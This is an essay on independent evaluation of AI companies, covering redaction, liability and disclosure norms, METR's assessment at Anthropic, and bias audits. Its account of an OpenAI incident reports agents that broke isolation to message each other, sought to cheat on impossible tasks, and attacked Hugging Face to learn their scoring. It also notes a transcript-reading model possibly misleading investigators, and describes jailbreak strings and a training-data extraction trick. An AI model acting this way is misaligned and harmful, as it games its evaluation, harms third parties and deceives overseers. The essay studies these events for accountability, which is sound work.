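Brundage and colleagues want to protect only auditors who follow established best practices, and they warn against creating a liability gap. If an auditor carelessly leaked users' records, for example, a broad immunity could leave the victims with nobody to sue. A narrower promise could cover testing and publication but leave auditors responsible for harm they cause others.

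Protecting most studies of bias carries little risk of sheltering malicious users. An evaluator who asks a chatbot to rate the same CV under two different names learns nothing that could help anyone build a weapon. A company could protect that kind of test without vetting the evaluators, and reserve the stricter conditions for researchers who try to extract dangerous information.

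## Limits on publishing what evaluators find

Evaluators who work with a company's permission have little reason to fear a lawsuit, but they usually have to accept limits on what they can publish. These limits became a public issue in September 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI offered to admit embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with nearly the same access as its staff. Such evaluators could see much more than outsiders can, so what they publish could harm the company more.

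### What publication can cost

A company may lose trade secrets, expose a security flaw or hand evidence to people who want to sue it. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some of its safety information could help malicious actors and that some is commercially sensitive, such as details of its computing power and training. Goyal and colleagues note that outsiders can use even API access to extract training data or to train a rival model on the answers.

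An evaluator can also leak information by accident. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, reported in a security update that attackers stole a key to public models in March 2026, and in May tried to reach internal data through a part of its system that METR had exposed by mistake (METR, 2026). METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. Under its confidentiality rules, it shares what it knows about unreleased models only with the researchers directly involved, who refer to the models by codename (METR, 2026).

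Evaluators risk losing future access. METR says that its work depends on good relationships with companies. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges that this affected the design of the project, which offered participating companies a "silent exit", meaning they could leave without the public knowing. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the companies that stayed were the ones with the least to hide.

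Publication can also harm the people in the data. In 2006 AOL released the searches of about 650,000 users with their names replaced by numbers, and *New York Times* reporters identified one of them from her searches. Totals can also reveal facts about individuals. If an audit states that an employer's software rejected all three disabled applicants, anyone who knows one of them learns that person's result.

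### Tests that lose their value

Published test questions can end up in the web text on which developers train language models, so a model may simply recall the answers. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues wrote more than a thousand school arithmetic problems that closely resembled those in a popular public test. Several families of models did worse on the new problems than on the public ones, but the leading models scored about the same on both.

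The same thing could happen to a bias test. A chatbot that has learned a well-known set of paired questions might answer them even-handedly and still rate real applicants differently by sex or race. Evaluators can keep their questions secret, but then other researchers cannot check whether the questions were good. Secrecy is also incomplete, because the company receives every question an evaluator sends to its API.

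The US standards agency NIST tests developers' face recognition software on photographs that the developers never see. They therefore cannot tune their software to the photographs, and readers can trust a public body to run the test properly. In 2019 NIST published results for 189 algorithms, many of which wrongly matched photographs of two different people 10 to 100 times as often for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. But developers took part voluntarily, and some large companies, including Amazon, did not submit their software.

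### The promise of editorial independence

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said external evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI said evaluators should have "editorial independence".

The AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition that includes METR, replied on September 18 with an open letter setting out its conditions. Its signatories included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. According to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026), the letter asked for:

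- the same access to systems, data, tools and workspaces as a company's own assessors;
- access to the board and other governing bodies;
- freedom to publish results;
- protection from retaliation;
- several evaluators at each company, with different specialities and points of view.

Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two people familiar with the private talks, who said both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that embedded evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. The negotiators discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Reuters did not name its sources, who may have had their own reasons for describing the talks this way.

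Both measures have drawbacks. Staff may speak less freely to an evaluator if a colleague is watching. Barring evaluators from working at two companies would reduce the risk of leaks, but few people have the skills for this work, and the ban would prevent anyone from comparing two companies' practices at first hand.

Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the six evaluators received company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic kept the authority to require redactions of some sensitive findings.

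That authority is compatible with Amodei's promise if "key findings" means only an evaluator's conclusions and not the evidence for them. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should publish as much of that evidence as they can. One argument is that nobody has settled how to measure the risk of losing control of AI, so an evaluator's verdict depends on difficult judgements that other scientists should be able to check. If evaluators published only verdicts, companies could also hire friendly evaluators and nobody would be able to tell.

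### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's first report from inside Anthropic was a test of how much evidence would remain after redaction. Anthropic had invited METR to examine whether AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the work. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at the company. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test results, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Chan and Huamani's Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that METR does not accept payment for its work, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

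METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3.

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which opens with a notice about how the company used this right. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said it removed the confidential details because they could help rival developers move faster.

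This is a serious reason. If the redacted material explained how Anthropic had sped up its research, publishing it could have helped competitors do the same, which many people who worry about AI would consider a harm in itself. But readers cannot judge whether this reason applies to all of the material without seeing it.

Outsiders can check some of METR's measurement, at least roughly, by comparing its figures with public test results for released models. METR based its estimate largely on Anthropic's version of a public index that combines many test results. On that index, scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. To explain the difference, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been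 too low, or that its models may be less tuned to such tests than other companies' models.

The cause of the speed-up is much harder to check. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of it, but called this estimate substantially uncertain. An outsider would need the internal data and interviews to make a better guess. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. The redactions therefore prevented outside scientists from offering their own interpretation where a second opinion would have been most useful. METR also saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, regrets Anthropic's redactions on that point.

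Outsiders still learned from METR's access to the private version of Anthropic's August risk report that the public wording had left out much of the company's uncertainty. They could not have learned this otherwise, and they have to take METR's word for it. The public version put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, but also called it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought that those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning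 threshold.

### The breach of Hugging Face

The other case began with an accident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into a piece of software through a specified flaw. Some of the tasks were impossible. Agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to exchange messages and looked for ways to cheat. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to find out how their tasks were scored.

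OpenAI invited three outside researchers to investigate, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms in unusual detail. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and had seven agreed questions to answer, including what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. Six of the questions resembled ones METR had proposed in an earlier article, and OpenAI requested the seventh. OpenAI also limited the investigation to the period from June 26 to July 13, which excluded similar message boards that agents had used in training since May and a later breach of OpenAI's own systems.

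The agreed questions did not include how the behaviour arose in training. One OpenAI researcher mentioned that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain why they followed one another's instructions, but the investigators could not pursue this. The Decoder has listed the access that METR thinks independent researchers need to find the root cause of an incident. The investigators had only part of it:

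| What METR says researchers need | What the investigators had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Ability to run every model involved | No queries to the main model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents; use of GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for most of the rest |
| Complete records of the agents' work | About 1,300 transcripts, covering slightly over 90% of activity on the main message board |
| Interviews with staff | Detailed conversations with nine researchers |
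| Searches of the training data | None |
| Retraining without parts of the data, for the deepest investigations | None |

OpenAI said that after the incident it had locked away the main model, even from its own researchers. That may have been a sensible precaution, but it meant nobody outside the company could test whether the model would behave the same way again.

The investigators also had little time. Three people working for six days would each have had to read about 72 transcripts a day, and many ran to millions of words or word fragments. They therefore relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, using about $400,000 in free credits. Some of the attacking agents had run on the same model. The investigators found that GPT-5.6 Sol made errors and described malicious acts too charitably, and they could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them.

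The evaluators' first visit was supposed to be their only one. OpenAI had given them about 285 transcripts that it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps in the data, the company invited them back and supplied a larger set chosen by a simpler search. They did not learn until the third visit that "PHASEONE", a word that appeared throughout the messages, referred to an agent, not a project stage. A report published after two days would have contained that mistake, and probably others.

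OpenAI could redact any non-public information. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, but the company allowed only 30 in the public version, citing intellectual property. The investigators paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases with curly brackets. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model. A notice on the first page states that the company removed nothing important to the conclusions apart from the redactions noted in the text.

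A reader can compare part of the story with Hugging Face's published timeline, which agrees on when the attack ended. The report also explains how the investigators chose and checked their data. For example, they picked 100 messages at random, tried to trace each to a transcript, and concluded that their transcripts included the agents behind well over 95% of the messages. But outsiders cannot repeat this check, because OpenAI has not released the transcripts. Cotra, one of the investigators, says they did not publish their prompts or code either, but maintains that for a careful reader "your interpretation of what it means is about as good as mine." That seems fair for the 30 raw quotations but too generous for the counts and summaries that an unreliable AI model helped produce.

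The investigators also disclosed that they knew a harsh report could discourage companies from inviting outsiders after the next accident. They say this influenced their decisions about drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. OpenAI did not have to invite anyone. Goyal and colleagues point out that the breach did not even trigger mandatory reporting under California's AI safety law, which defines a "critical safety incident" narrowly.

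### What carries over to research on bias

Both cases are about the abilities and safety of advanced AI, not whether it treats groups of people unequally. But a company that invites an evaluator to study bias could also choose the questions and dates, supply selected records and ask for redactions. Pymetrics, for example, could remove confidential information from the hiring study but could not veto its findings.

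The case for secrecy is weaker in most bias research. A table of how many men and women a tool recommended reveals almost nothing about how to build the tool and would not help anyone attack it. Other people can often check the finding. If an evaluator publishes the CVs they sent to a chatbot, anyone with an account can send them again, as long as the company still offers the same version.

Trade secrets are more of an obstacle to explaining bias than to detecting it. The health-risk algorithm was biased because its developer had trained it to predict costs, and a developer might well regard its choice of target as confidential. A hiring vendor might also regard its training data or the features its model uses as confidential. If a company had the redaction rights that Anthropic and OpenAI had, readers might learn that a tool rejected more women but not why.

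Bias evaluators may also struggle to gain access inside AI companies. Besides METR, Anthropic has named SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators. Goyal and colleagues contrast a small group of embedded evaluators, who have deep access, with a much larger group of outsiders, who have more independence but less access. Most people who study discrimination will probably remain outsiders, which makes their findings easier to publish.

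### Flaws found by uninvited researchers

A researcher who finds a flaw without being invited to look for it has signed no agreement with the company and can publish the flaw, but has to decide whether to tell the company first. Under coordinated disclosure, a long-standing custom in software security, the researcher reports the flaw privately, gives the company time to fix it (often 90 days), and then publishes.

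Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues followed the custom of telling the developer before publishing. In 2023 they found that ChatGPT, when asked to repeat a single word forever, eventually began to print passages from its training data, some of which included people's contact details. They told OpenAI at the end of August and published in late November. Publishing at once could have exposed more people's details, but not publishing at all would have left other developers unaware of the danger.

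The custom does not fit AI systems perfectly. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposes three changes. Researchers would file standard reports that identify the system, describe the flaw and explain how to reproduce it. Developers would run disclosure programmes that accept reports of all kinds of flaws, including harmful or biased answers, and give good-faith researchers a safe harbour. A shared body would pass each report to everyone the flaw might affect.

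The last of these mattered because there was no common channel for reporting AI flaws. Researchers had to find the right address at each company, and many companies' programmes covered only conventional security problems. Someone who found that a chatbot gave worse medical advice to women might have been able to report it only through a customer service form.

The same flaw can also affect models from several companies. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues used openly available models to develop strings of odd-looking text that made the models answer harmful requests. Many of the strings also worked on closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, though much less well on some than on others. If a researcher tells only one developer about such a flaw and then publishes, attackers can use it on the other developers' models. Companies that have built products on those models also need to know,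 and the researcher may not know who they are.

There is less reason to delay publishing evidence of bias. A security flaw becomes more dangerous once attackers know about it, but a rejected applicant is no worse off if the public learns that a hiring tool favours men. Delay can harm applicants, because the tool goes on rejecting people who don't know they might have a complaint. A short wait still gives the company a chance to point out mistakes in the findings. Buolamwini and Gebru sent their Gender Shades results to the three companies before publishing them. A deadline for repairs makes less sense, since retraining a model may take longer than 90 days and the evaluator might have to rerun the whole test to see whether it worked.

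### Comparing the remedies

The most direct remedy is to limit what a company may redact. Anthropic and OpenAI could redact any non-public information, which covers nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns. A contract could instead list what may be redacted, such as users' data, instructions for an attack and specific training methods, and require a reason for each redaction. Redactions could also expire, since a training method that would help a rival today may be common knowledge in two years. Companies and evaluators would still argue over borderline cases. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what companies consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. An independent party would have to settle these disputes, and a company that feared losing them might show evaluators less.

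Notices of what a company has removed are easier to provide, and METR already uses them. After METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, for example, Sato listed what METR had cut: details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning and some background on an interim report. None of it had changed METR's conclusions. Readers of a notice like the one in the Anthropic assessment, by contrast, learn that they are missing most of the best evidence.

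But a notice that material has been removed depends on the evaluator's judgement. METR admits that deciding which removals matter is subjective, and that its *Frontier Risk Report* lost some interesting supporting details without any notice. Some of Anthropic's redactions were hard to describe without revealing what had been removed. An evaluator can also review the redactions a company makes to its own report, as METR (2026) did when Anthropic shared an unredacted report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work. When the evaluator's own report has been cut, someone else needs to review the cuts.

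Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a redacted version of an audit and giving the full one to the company's board and executives and, in some cases, to regulators. This would keep the redacted details from rivals, and a regulator that received the full version could use its legal powers to act on the evidence. The regulator would need enough expertise to notice a problem, which New York's agency lacked when it reviewed published bias audits. It would also need the will to act, and Chan and Huamani note that the Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves on safety. The public would still be relying on someone else's judgement, but not on that of an evaluator who wants the company to grant them access again.

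Brundage and colleagues also want urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. One option is a fund supported by the whole industry. It would help most where auditors compete for clients, as they do for New York's bias audits. It would have changed little at Anthropic or OpenAI, because METR took no payment from either company, yet the Hugging Face investigators still worried about discouraging future invitations. To remove that worry, whoever runs the fund would also have to choose the evaluators, and the companies would have to give them access.
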